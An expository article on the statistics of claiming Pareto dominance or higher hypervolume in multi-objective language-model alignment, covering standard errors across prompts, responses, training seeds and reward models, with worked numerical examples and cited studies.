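# Declaring Pareto dominance from noisy reward-model scores: hypervolume, confidence and multiple comparisons

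## Pareto dominance, hypervolume and reward-model scores: the background

Multi-objective alignment is the tuning of a language model toward several qualities, or objectives, at once, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. These objectives often conflict. For example, a thorough answer to a dangerous question is more helpful than a flat refusal but also more harmful. Developers therefore usually look for a range of good compromises rather than one best model, so comparing two methods means comparing two such ranges.

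Pareto dominance and hypervolume come from multi-objective optimization. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The hypervolume of a set of models measures how much of the space of possible scores the set covers. Researchers compute both from automatic judges' average scores on a limited number of prompts. A claim about dominance or hypervolume can therefore be wrong about the models even when it correctly describes the measured scores.

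### The usual experiment

The automatic judge is a reward model, which is trained to take a prompt and a response and return a number meant to stand in for human judgement on one objective. Reward models also supply the training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a language model so that its responses score higher. When there are several objectives, each has its own reward model, and preference weights set how much each one counts. For example, a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness and 0.2 on helpfulness is meant to produce a cautious model that still tries to be helpful.

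Methods differ in how they use the weights. The one that takes the most compute trains a separate model for every setting. Others train one model per objective and blend them afterwards. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) train a single model, MAESTRO, which takes the weights as part of the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful."

Researchers evaluate the different methods in much the same way. Lee and colleagues use eleven settings of the two weights, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. At each setting, the model generates answers to a set of test prompts, and one reward model per objective scores every answer. The researchers average the scores for each objective and plot the resulting score vector as a point. The eleven points show the trade-offs that the method can offer.

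Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, use the same eleven settings to test a method that steers a frozen language model while it generates text. They test on about 1,500 prompts with two public reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. For three objectives, they use 36 settings to cover the possible mixtures, while Lee and colleagues use 13. *Meta-Aligner* (2026) draws 2,000 test prompts at random and again takes the mean score on each objective.

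Researchers agree much less on how many times to repeat a training run. Each run depends on a random starting condition, called the training seed, so the same method gives a different model with another seed. Lee and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation of hypervolume over five seeds. In the main utility table of *Evolutionary Soups* (2026), two methods have three seeds each and the other four have a single run. Xie and colleagues report one hypervolume per method with no measure of spread.

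### Dominance and the Pareto front

A candidate here is any model, checkpoint or preference setting under comparison, and higher scores are better. Much of the optimization literature minimizes instead, which reverses the inequalities. Candidate A weakly dominates candidate B if A scores at least as high as B on every objective. Two candidates with identical scores weakly dominate each other, so weak dominance alone does not mean that A is better.

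Ordinary Pareto dominance also requires A to be strictly higher on at least one objective. He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, define optimality for language models accordingly: a model is Pareto optimal if no other model is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Strict dominance requires A to be higher on every objective. The two names are easy to confuse because the definition of ordinary dominance also includes the phrase "strictly better". From here on, "dominates" without a qualifier means ordinary dominance.

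Often neither candidate dominates the other. If A is more helpful and B is more harmless, the two are incomparable, and the choice between them depends entirely on someone's preferences. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates.

A sweep over eleven settings can produce fewer than eleven points on the front. On a summarization task, with one reward model for the quality of the summary and another for its faithfulness to the original post, Lee and colleagues found that many of their points were dominated. They attributed this to the two reward models scoring responses almost independently, which leaves little trade-off between the scores.

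The same relations apply to whole sets. *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers* (Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues, 2003) defines one set as weakly dominating another if, for every point in the second, the first contains a point at least as good on all objectives. The first set is "better" if, in addition, the second does not weakly dominate it. Both relations fail if the second set contains even one point that no point in the first weakly dominates.

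### Hypervolume by hand

Suppose a method produces three candidates whose scores for helpfulness and harmlessness are P = (1, 4), Q = (3, 3) and R = (4, 1). None dominates another. To measure the set, we need a reference point, a fixed lower corner that every candidate beats on every objective. We use (0, 0).

Each candidate dominates a rectangle that runs from the reference point up to its scores. The rectangles have areas 4, 9 and 4, but they overlap, so their sum of 17 counts some regions more than once. Hypervolume is the area of their union. With two objectives, it is easy to calculate by cutting the union into vertical strips, each as high as the best harmlessness score among the candidates that reach that far to the right.

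| Helpfulness from | to | Height | Candidate that sets the height | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | P | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | Q | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | R | 1 |

The hypervolume is 4 + 6 + 1 = 11. Another candidate at (2, 2) would add nothing because its rectangle lies inside Q's. With three objectives, the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume.

If one set is better than another in the sense of Zitzler and colleagues, its hypervolume is larger. This is because every rectangle of the worse set lies inside some rectangle of the better one, and the better set has at least one point whose rectangle extends beyond all those of the worse set. Branke (2023) calls this property Pareto-compliance in *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise*.

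The converse is false. Suppose a rival method offers only one candidate, at (3.5, 3.5). Its hypervolume is 3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25, more than the first set's 11, but it dominates only Q. P is still the most harmless candidate and R the most helpful, so a user who cares mostly about one objective would be right to prefer the set with the smaller hypervolume.

Other indices share this limitation. Zitzler and colleagues prove that no single number computed for each set separately, and no finite list of such numbers, can determine in general whether one set is better than another. If one set has a larger hypervolume, the other set is not better, but the two may well be incomparable.

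The ranking also depends on the reference point. If it moves from (0, 0) to (−2, −2), the three-candidate set has hypervolume 18 + 10 + 3 = 31 and the single rival has 5.5 × 5.5 = 30.25, which reverses their order even though no model has changed. A lower reference point gives more credit to extreme candidates like P and R.

The choice of reference point varies between papers and sometimes within one. *APEX* (2026), a study of image generation, uses a different reference configuration for each of three kinds of comparison. Lee and colleagues take the lowest score that any method reached on each objective and subtract a tenth of the range, so adding one poor baseline can change every method's hypervolume.

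Hypervolume also multiplies the reward models' units together, so values from different studies are not on a common scale. The best value for helpfulness and harmlessness is 129.16 in Xie and colleagues' main comparison and 10.59 in Lee and colleagues' results on BeaverTails, a set of safety-related questions, but this difference does not show which method is better.

Even with a fixed reference point, the front with the higher hypervolume may not be the one a reader would call better. In *On The Use of Hypervolume for Diversity Measurement of Pareto Front Approximations*, Jiang, Yang and Li compare two sets of truly optimal points, one evenly spread and one visibly uneven. The uneven set had a slightly higher hypervolume at all seven reference points they tried, with 0.4453 against 0.4441 in one case. They attribute this to hypervolume's bias toward the bulging middle of a front, where a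 point adds more area than elsewhere.

### True scores and estimated scores

So far we have treated the scores as known, but in practice they are always estimates. Lee and colleagues define a model's performance on an objective as the expected value of its reward-model score, averaged over the whole distribution of prompts and all the responses the model might give. We call this the true mean. An experiment estimates it by averaging the scores over the prompts in the test set and the responses the model happened to write. The true front consists of the candidates that no other candidate dominates by true means. The observed front is computed the same way from the estimates, and it is the only one that anybody can plot.

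"True" here refers only to the reward model's scores, which may differ from a person's judgment, and adding more prompts won't fix a reward model that gives high scores to the wrong things. It also refers to one trained model, whereas a claim about a training method has to hold across seeds as well.

Individual scores can vary a lot. Xie and colleagues print responses to one prompt at several settings. For PARM, the earlier method that theirs modifies, the helpfulness score rose from 4.63 to 7.68 when the weight on helpfulness was reduced from all to nine-tenths of the total. They interpret the increase as a sign that PARM mixes up its objectives. They may be right, but one prompt is not enough to distinguish that explanation from ordinary variation between responses. This is why scores are averaged over a thousand prompts or more, which reduces the error but does not remove it.

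The problem also arises outside language models. *An Introduction to Multiobjective Simulation Optimization* (Hunter, Applegate and colleagues, 2019) surveys the general version, in which each objective is an expected value that analysts can observe only with random error. Its examples include rules for allocating donor livers and the design of power plants, where each simulation run corresponds to a scored response here.

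### Three ways for noise to mislead

Branke distinguishes three errors and credits the first two to Hunter and colleagues. The candidates P, Q and R can illustrate all three if we now take their scores to be true means.

Error by exclusion is the loss of a good candidate. Suppose we add a candidate T with true scores (2, 3.1). T belongs on the true front because Q beats it on helpfulness but scores slightly lower on harmlessness. If the test prompts happen to understate T's harmlessness by 0.2, its estimated scores are (2, 2.9) and Q appears to dominate it. T is then dropped, and a user never gets the chance to choose it.

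The reverse error is to include a dominated point in the Pareto front. If S, with true scores (2.9, 2.9), replaces T in the example, Q dominates S by only 0.1 points on each objective. If the reward model then overstates S's harmlessness by 0.2, S scores (2.9, 3.1) and appears to be a new compromise between P and Q.

An error of 0.2 or less was enough to cause each mistake, because the candidates' scores were close together. Neighboring settings in a fine sweep of the weights are likely to have similarly close scores, so a denser sweep makes the curve look smoother but also creates more chances to misplace a point on it. The statistical literature on choosing among noisy alternatives gives the two mistakes separate probabilities, and *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020) describes procedures that minimize a weighted sum of those probabilities.

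The third error, which Branke stresses, can happen even when the observed front contains exactly the right candidates. Suppose the candidates are again only P, Q and R, and a user puts weight 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness. R is the right choice for this user because its true means are worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1, while Q's are worth 3.0. If both of Q's scores come out 0.2 too high, all three candidates are still on the observed front, but Q appears to be worth 3.2 and the user picks it. The user loses 0.1 in true value through this error by selection, and checking which candidates are on the front would never reveal it. Branke's remedy is to score a set by the true value of what users would pick from the noisy estimates.

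The errors are also not independent. If T had been among the candidates, the same overestimate of Q would have pushed T off the observed front as well.

### Three claims a paper may make

The simplest claim is that A dominates B. For example, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) claims that its 1.3-billion-parameter models "Pareto-dominate baselines". Such a claim needs evidence on every objective for the same pair of candidates, and formal tests of dominance require this. A large gain in helpfulness cannot make up for doubt about harmlessness. Some claims compare whole methods. Lee and colleagues, for instance, write that MAESTRO dominates two other single-model methods across the range of preferences. For a claim like this to hold, every point on the rival's curve needs a counterpart that matches or beats it.

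A different claim is that A is on the front, meaning that no other candidate dominates it. For this to be true, A must beat each rival on at least one objective (or tie it exactly on all of them, which hardly ever happens with averaged scores). A lack of evidence that any rival dominates A is not enough to support the claim, because with few enough prompts no dominance could be shown and every candidate would count as being on the front.

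Another claim is that A's front has the larger hypervolume. Xie and colleagues report a hypervolume of 129.16 against 108.95 for PARM, an improvement of 18.5%. Evidence for such a claim has to cover the whole set of points at once, at a stated reference point. If the claim is about the method rather than one trained copy of it, the evidence also has to cover several seeds. Authors sometimes use hypervolume to support a claim of dominance. *One Model for All* (2026) describes its method, MOC, as dominating the baselines "in terms of overall Pareto front quality", with hypervolume among the supporting measures. But even if MOC's hypervolume were known without error to be higher, a baseline could still offer a compromise that MOC cannot match.

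## Working out how uncertain each score is

How uncertain a score is depends on what the claim is about. "A is more helpful than B" can refer to two particular checkpoints (saved sets of weights) or to the training methods that produced them. A company choosing which of two finished models to release needs to compare the checkpoints, while a researcher recommending a training method needs to compare the methods, because other people will train their own models with their own seeds.

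Leaving aside errors in the reward models, a claim about specific checkpoints is uncertain only because it is based on a sample of prompts and responses. A claim about training methods is also uncertain because results vary with the training seed. If a researcher trains one checkpoint with each of two methods and tests both on a million prompts, the researcher will know very precisely how those two checkpoints compare, but not how the methods would compare with other seeds.

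### Standard errors for particular checkpoints

The usual measure of uncertainty is the standard error, which is the standard deviation an average would have if we repeated the whole experiment many times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives standard errors for language-model tests by treating the n test questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen pool. If a model scores sᵢ on prompt i and its average is s̄, then

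SE = √[ Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n − 1) ] / √n

The standard error (SE) of the mean score s̄ is the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by the square root of the number of prompts. A 95% confidence interval is s̄ ± 1.96 × SE. The individual scores do not have to be normally distributed, because the average of many independent scores is approximately normal (the central limit theorem). The formula therefore works for reward-model scores as well as right-or-wrong marks.

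With a standard deviation of 1.0, the standard error of the mean score is 0.167 on 36 prompts, 0.045 on 500 and 0.022 on 2,000. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) mentions a 36-sample evaluation whose ranking changed when it was expanded to 500 samples. This is unsurprising, since the standard error with 36 samples is almost four times that with 500.

If A and B answer the same prompts, we can do better than compare two separate averages. Some prompts tend to draw high scores whichever model answers, and others draw low ones. This shared variation cancels when we subtract B's score from A's on each prompt. Miller applies the same formula to the paired differences dᵢ:

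SE(A − B) = √[ Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1) ] / √n

How much this helps depends on how strongly the two models' scores correlate across prompts, since Var(d) = Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B). Suppose both models have a standard deviation of 1.0 and the correlation is 0.5. The variance of the differences is then 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the standard error on 2,000 prompts is 0.022. If we ignored the pairing, we would get 0.032 and would need twice as many prompts to make up for it. (Miller's own example with this correlation gives a variance reduction of a third, but Miller's formula gives a half, so the printed figure looks like an arithmetic slip.)

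The paired standard error depends partly on the correlation between the two sets of scores, so a reader cannot work it out from the two averages and their error bars alone. Miller therefore recommends that reports include the difference, its standard error and the correlation.

These formulas assume that the prompts are independent. A test set breaks the assumption if it contains several turns of one conversation or several rewordings of one request. If one prompt in such a cluster favors A, the others probably do too, so together they carry less information than their number suggests. Miller's correction for paired differences is

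SE = (1/n) × √[ Σ over clusters of (sum of dᵢ − d̄ within the cluster)² ]

We add up the deviations within each cluster before squaring, so the standard error grows when they have the same sign. For example, with 1,000 conversations of two prompts each, a standard deviation of 1.0 and a correlation of 0.5 within each conversation, accounting for the clusters raises the standard error from 0.022 to 0.027. When each cluster holds a single prompt, the result is almost identical to that of the earlier formula. For one model's average, we use its scores in place of the differences.

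The correction can be much larger. Miller applied it to Anthropic models' scores on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points. On MGSM, which repeats 250 mathematics questions in several languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, it rose by only a tenth.

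### Prompts and responses as separate sources

An error bar computed from one response per prompt already covers chance variation in both the choice of prompts and the sampling of responses, because each score depends on both. Separating the two sources still helps show whether to collect more prompts or more responses per prompt.

Miller splits each score into the average the model would get on that prompt over many attempts, xᵢ, and the luck of the particular attempt, whose variance is σᵢ². If the model answers each prompt K times and we average the K scores, then

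Var(s̄) = [ Var(x) + mean(σᵢ²) / K ] / n

Extra answers per question shrink only the second term in the brackets. Miller works through the case where answers are marked right or wrong and the questions' difficulty is evenly spread, so that Var(x) is 1/12 and the mean of σᵢ² is 1/6. Compared with one answer per question, two cut the total variance by a third, four by a half and six by five-ninths. No number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

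With K responses to each of n prompts, the standard error has to come from the n per-prompt averages. Treating all nK scores as independent would make it too small, because responses to the same prompt tend to get similar scores.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, after pairing, the response term (the variation between a model's answers to the same question) was typically larger than the variation between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores was about 6 percentage points without pairing, 4 with pairing, and 1 to 2 with pairing and averaging over many answers.

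All of Wang's data come from tests whose questions have correct answers, and Wang leaves open whether the pattern holds elsewhere. A mark can change from 0 to 1 between two attempts at the same problem, whereas two responses in a similar tone may get similar reward-model scores. Researchers can check this by generating two responses to each of a few hundred prompts, which takes little compute. Half the average squared difference between the two scores estimates the response variance.

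Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, to reduce variance. Doing so changes the model's behavior and may just move the variance from responses to prompts. In one of Miller's examples, a true-or-false test, dropping the temperature to zero removes the response variance but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. A team that will deploy its model at temperature zero should still test it at that setting.

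### Adding the training seed

Miller's formulas have no term for the training seed. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends them to more than two models, with separate terms for questions and clusters, but it has no seed term either. Both sets of formulas work for claims about checkpoints, but we have to add a seed term ourselves to make claims about methods.

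We cannot treat variation between training seeds as more response noise, because a training seed changes the model's weights and can shift its scores on thousands of prompts in the same direction. Response noise is independent across responses, so it averages out over many prompts. Wang points out that variance falls in proportion to the number of questions for the seeds used to generate answers, but not for the seeds used in training.

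Wang also compared models that differed only in their training seed. On the nq benchmark, significant differences between these models appeared more often than chance would produce if the models were equally good, while on HellaSwag they appeared less often. The differences on nq may well have been real differences between checkpoints, but they were not evidence about training methods, because all the models were trained with the same one.

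Suppose, then, that we train each method with S seeds and match the first run of A with the first run of B, the second with the second, and so on. Every checkpoint answers the same n prompts K times. The variance of the average difference is

Var(d̄) = σ²(seed) / S + σ²(prompt) / n + σ²(response) / (S × n × K)

Here σ(seed) is the standard deviation, across matched runs, of the true difference between A's and B's checkpoints. The prompt term measures how much the expected difference varies between prompts, and the response term measures the randomness of individual responses. The effect of a seed may also vary between prompts, but with thousands of prompts this adds very little, so we leave it in the last term.

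σ²(seed) is not divided by the number of prompts, n, so the seed term sets a minimum variance that more testing cannot lower. Suppose each method has three seeds, the seed standard deviation of the difference is 0.05, and the per-prompt paired differences, averaged over seeds and responses, have a standard deviation of 1.0. The 1.0 includes variation from both prompts and responses, so the variance is 0.05²/3 + 1.0²/n.

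| Prompts | Seed part of the variance | Prompt and response part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.00083 | 0.00050 | 0.037 |
| 20,000 | 0.00083 | 0.00005 | 0.030 |
| Unlimited | 0.00083 | 0 | 0.029 |

Using ten times as many prompts reduces the standard error by less than a fifth, to about 0.030. Adding three more seeds per method with the original 2,000 prompts would reduce it to about the same value. If we had ignored variation between seeds, we would have reported standard errors of 0.022 for 2,000 prompts and 0.007 for 20,000, and the second is less than a quarter of the correct value.

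Papers often make the opposite omission and report only the spread over seeds. If every run uses the same test prompts, an unlucky set of prompts shifts all the scores together, so the spread doesn't reflect it. The spread over seeds covers the seed and response terms, but we still have to add the prompt term.

When we estimate the seed standard deviation from the same three runs, the multiplier 1.96 is too small because the estimate is so imprecise. If scores are normally distributed across runs, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to more than six times the estimate. The correct multiplier for three runs, from Student's t distribution, is then 4.30. With unlimited prompts, this widens the interval in the example from ±0.057 to ±0.124.

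When one model serves all eleven preference settings, as in MAESTRO, an unlucky seed can shift all eleven points on the curve at once. If a method trains a separate model for each setting, the seed variation is independent at each point, so the curve may look more ragged even if that variation is no larger.

### How large seed variation is in practice

Several studies repeat reinforcement-learning fine-tuning with three seeds and report the spread in benchmark accuracy. Most use GRPO, a common algorithm that rewards each answer relative to other answers to the same question. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant called VEPO on six mathematics benchmarks. *QLPO* (2026) compares GRPO with a method that favors shorter answers, on five benchmarks. *PRIOR* (2026) runs GRPO on a vision-language model from two starting points, and *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trains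 models to write code.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | What the figures compare | Seed standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 1.5 billion | GRPO / VEPO | 0.46 / 0.60 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 7 billion | GRPO / VEPO | 0.44 / 0.40 |
| *QLPO* | 3 billion | GRPO / QLPO | 0.7 / 0.6 |
| *QLPO* | 7 billion | GRPO / QLPO | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| *PRIOR* | 7 billion | Two starting points | 0.19 / 1.08 |
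| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7 billion | Three sets of tests | about 0.7 to 1.0 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32 billion | Three sets of tests | about 0.5 or less |

Most of these values lie between 0.4 and 1.1 points, which is small but larger than some improvements that papers report. QLPO beat GRPO by 0.3 points on one model and 0.4 on the other, and the paper describes these gains as small relative to seed variation. QLPO's reductions in answer length, 27% and 49%, are much clearer.

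Averaging over benchmarks also hides larger variation on individual ones. In *PRIOR*, the starting point with the pooled spread of 1.08 had a spread of 3.36 on CharXiv alone. The other starting point had a pooled spread of 0.19, but this difference doesn't establish that the first makes training less stable. With three runs each, a ratio at least this extreme would arise about 6% of the time even if both had the same true spread.

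The formula uses the variation across seeds in the difference between the two methods, which can be much smaller than the variation of either method. *The Illusion of Diversity* ran both methods with seeds 0, 1 and 2. VEPO's gains on the smaller model were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, which have a standard deviation of only 0.17. We would expect about 0.76 if the two methods' runs had varied independently. Runs with the same seed apparently rose and fell together, so matching seeds between methods can be worthwhile, although three pairs are too few to show that it always works.

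Scores from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, can vary much more. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained the same Greek reasoning configuration three times, changing only the random seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. Their usual error bar for a test of this size, ±3.4 points, accounted only for the choice of test questions.

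The three scores look more like two normal runs and one failure than like even scatter. If such failures are occasional, a study with three seeds could easily miss them and report a small spread. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that, at a standard deviation of 4.4, they would need about 11 seeds per configuration to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power. An effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. They could not run that many seeds in either case. They also cite earlier work that argued for treating variation between training runs as the error bar that matters.

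Large spreads also appear in *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI coding agents try to improve a 4-billion-parameter model. Most standard deviations over three seeds were between one and three points, but the standard deviation was 5.6 points for one agent's mathematics score and 6.9 for another's coding score.

The spread also depends on how much of the training the researchers repeat. *WinDOM* (2026), a study of models that locate items on a computer screen, starts three GRPO runs from the same checkpoint. The seed determines which 8,000 prompts the run uses, their order and the responses sampled during training. Testing is deterministic and the earlier supervised stage ran only once, so the whole spread comes from the GRPO stage. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that its seed figures also measure variation only in the final stage of training, not in the full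 pipeline. If a paper's method includes the supervised stage, its seeds should cover that stage too.

These studies measure accuracy, so their figures do not translate directly into reward-model scores. Lee and colleagues do report standard deviations for reward-model scores. For harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, they average each method's preference-weighted score over the eleven settings. The standard deviation of this average over five seeds is 0.040 for MAESTRO and 0.021 for Bone Soups, a method that blends several trained models. If the five seeds are separate training runs that vary independently between methods, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of about 0.045, close to the 0.05 in our example. Scores at individual settings probably vary more than the average. The score at each method's worst-served setting had a standard deviation of up to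 0.078 on the same task and up to 0.125 for humor and helpfulness.

### Errors on different objectives move together

In a multi-objective comparison, each reward model scores the same responses to the same prompts, so the errors in the scores are correlated across objectives. If A happens to refuse more of the sampled prompts than it usually would, its harmlessness score may come out too high and its helpfulness score too low. Separate error bars do not show this correlation.

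To include the correlation, we keep each prompt's paired differences together as a vector with one entry per objective. For objectives 1 and 2, the covariance between the two average differences is

Cov(d̄₁, d̄₂) = [ Σ(dᵢ₁ − d̄₁)(dᵢ₂ − d̄₂) / (n − 1) ] / n

For independent prompts and fixed checkpoints, the errors in the two averages have the same correlation as the paired differences. This correlation affects how often A appears better than B on both objectives when they are truly equal on both. That happens 25% of the time if the errors are independent, about 14% of the time if their correlation is −0.65, and about 36% of the time if it is +0.65.

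Lee and colleagues provide some evidence on how reward models relate. They computed the rank correlation between two reward models' scores on responses from a model that had been through only supervised fine-tuning, so its training favored neither objective. They also measured how often the two reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

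| Task | Objectives | Same order | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (dialogue) | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.652 |
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.657 |
| BeaverTails | Humor and helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.431 |
| HH-RLHF (dialogue) | Humor and helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.351 |
| Reddit summaries | Summary quality and faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.191 |

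These figures show how strongly the objectives conflict across one model's responses. The covariance formula needs the correlation between paired differences, so −0.65 is the wrong value to use there. Much of the conflict may come from the prompts. A dangerous question may lead both models to refuse, which scores high on harmlessness and low on helpfulness, while an innocent question may lead both to give answers with the reverse pattern. Pairing removes whatever the two models' scores have in common on each prompt, and the correlation between the remaining differences can have a different size or even the opposite sign.

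A small invented example shows this. Each cell gives harmlessness first and helpfulness second.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4.5, 0.5) | (4, 0) | (+0.5, +0.5) |
| 2 | (2.5, 0.5) | (3, 1) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| 3 | (1.5, 3.5) | (1, 3) | (+0.5, +0.5) |
| 4 | (−0.5, 3.5) | (0, 4) | (−0.5, −0.5) |

Across responses, the correlation between harmlessness and helpfulness is −0.83 for A and −1 for B. The paired differences have a correlation of +1, because on each prompt one model wrote the better response by both standards. Real data will be less extreme, but only the paired differences from the actual comparison can show how they are correlated. Any experiment that saves its scores for each prompt has these differences available.

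Scores on different objectives can also covary across seeds. A training run that ends up unusually cautious will probably score higher on harmlessness and lower on helpfulness across the whole test set. For claims about methods, we therefore need the covariance between objectives across seeds, divided by S, as well as the covariance across prompts. Three runs are far too few to estimate the covariance across seeds well. With three points, a correlation must exceed 0.997 in absolute value to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level.

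## Allowing for error in the reward models themselves

The standard errors in the last section take the reward models as given. Replacing one with another reward model for the same objective would change the averages, and a larger test set would not reduce this change. We will call a reward model that evaluates candidates a scorer, since it may not be the one used to train them.

### Three kinds of error

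"Reward-model noise" can refer to three different errors. The first, response-level error, is a reward model's chance mistake on a single response. Most reward models always give the same text the same score, so scoring a response again will not reveal this error. It shows up when an irrelevant change in wording changes the score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests for it with questions that have several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A reward model that rates "red" far above "green" is making a response-level error.

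*RMGAP* (2026) measures how consistently a scorer ranks responses when the prompt is paraphrased. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had a consistency of 58.0%, while DeepSeek-V3.2, a general language model prompted to rank all the responses at once, had 10.1%. Their accuracies at picking the better of two responses were much closer, at 70.0% and 67.8%, so accuracy is a poor guide to consistency.

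Scorer-specific error is a consistent mistake that one scorer makes about some type of response and other scorers do not. For example, one scorer may score lists half a point too high, while another with a different seed or different training data does not. Shared bias is a consistent mistake that all the available scorers make. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) links biases in four reward models to imbalances in the Skywork preference dataset, on which all four were trained. It also warns that a reward model can turn a slight pattern in the data into a strong preference. Averaging the four scores would not remove such a bias.

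Put together, these give

score = true quality + shared bias + scorer-specific error + response-level error

Suppose R scorers rate A's and B's responses to the same n prompts, and we average A's advantage over all prompts and scorers. If the checkpoints are fixed and the scorers' specific errors are independent, the variance of this average is

Var(d̄) = σ²(scorer) / R + σ²(sampling) / n + σ²(response) / (n × R)

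σ(scorer) is the standard deviation, across scorers, of the error in A's average advantage. The sampling term covers the choice of prompts and the responses the models happened to write, and the response term covers scorers' errors on individual responses. More prompts shrink the sampling and response terms, and more scorers shrink the scorer and response terms. Shared bias is not in the formula because it shifts every estimate by the same amount, so adding prompts or scorers will not reduce it.

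For example, let σ(scorer) be 0.1, σ²(sampling) 0.8 and σ²(response) 0.2. One scorer's paired differences then have a standard deviation of 1.0, as in the last section.

| Scorers | Prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.102 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 0.045 |

Scoring ten times as many prompts with one scorer barely reduces the standard error, but using five scorers halves it. A bias of 0.05 shared by all the scorers would shift the estimate by 0.05 in every row.

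If we apply the paired formula from the last section to one scorer's 2,000 differences, we get 0.022 instead of 0.102. The smaller figure correctly describes how much this scorer's average would vary with new prompts and responses, but as an error bar for quality it is too small by a factor of nearly five. We can't detect this problem from one scorer's data, because we need at least two scorers to estimate σ(scorer).

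### Why pairing does not remove scorer error

Pairing removes any error that adds the same amount to both models' scores on a prompt. One such error comes from the way reward models learn. Their training data usually consist of pairs of responses, with a label for the one that people preferred. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard formula for such data, the probability that people prefer response y₂ to y₁ on prompt x is

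P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])

Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so a reward model fits the data equally well if we add a constant to its reward for every response to a prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that different reward models may have different constants. This doesn't affect a paired comparison, because the constant cancels when we subtract B's score from A's.

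An error that depends on the response does not disappear, because A and B write different kinds of response. In one of Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, a model trained by reinforcement learning for helpfulness put lists in about half of its answers, compared with about 8% of the responses in the preference data. Suppose A uses lists at the higher rate, B at the lower rate, and the scorer overrates responses with lists by 0.5 points. A's average advantage is then 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.21 points too large, however many prompts we use, which is more than nine times the standard error of 0.022.

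Training makes the problem worse, because reinforcement learning favors responses that the scorer overrates as well as good ones. If the same scorer then evaluates the model, its errors inflate the model's score. Lee and colleagues use the same reward models for training and for their main results. When every candidate has trained against the same scorer, part of the inflation may cancel, but a candidate that shifted further toward responses the scorer overrates will still gain more.

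### Reward models that differ only in their seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much reward models vary when only the random seed changes. They pretrained the T5 language model from scratch with five seeds at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each pretrained model with five more seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On the preference data for summaries and for helpful dialogue, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 25 models was at most 0.8 percentage points.

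The reward models nevertheless often disagreed about individual responses. Given two responses to the same prompt, the largest reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed about which was better 22% of the time on summaries and 19% of the time on dialogue. For those that shared a pretraining run, the figure was 14% on both tasks. With 16 responses to choose from, reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best one more than half the time.

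A second experiment measured how much selection exploits a reward model's errors. The researchers generated many responses to each prompt and kept the one that a given reward model scored highest. They then compared that model's score for the response with the scores that other reward models gave it. The table shows the averages for the largest reward models.

| Task | Single random response | Winner, by the reward model that chose it | Winner, by others from the same pretraining run | Winner, by others from different runs |
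|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | 0.673 | 2.881 | 2.631 | 2.349 |
| Dialogue, best of 32 | 0.588 | 2.293 | 2.097 | 1.963 |

On summaries, selection appeared to raise the score by 2.21 when measured with the reward model used for selection, but by only 1.68 when measured with reward models from other pretraining runs. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore specific to one reward model. On dialogue, it was about a fifth. These figures may understate the problem, because all the reward models for a task were trained on the same preference data and could share its biases.

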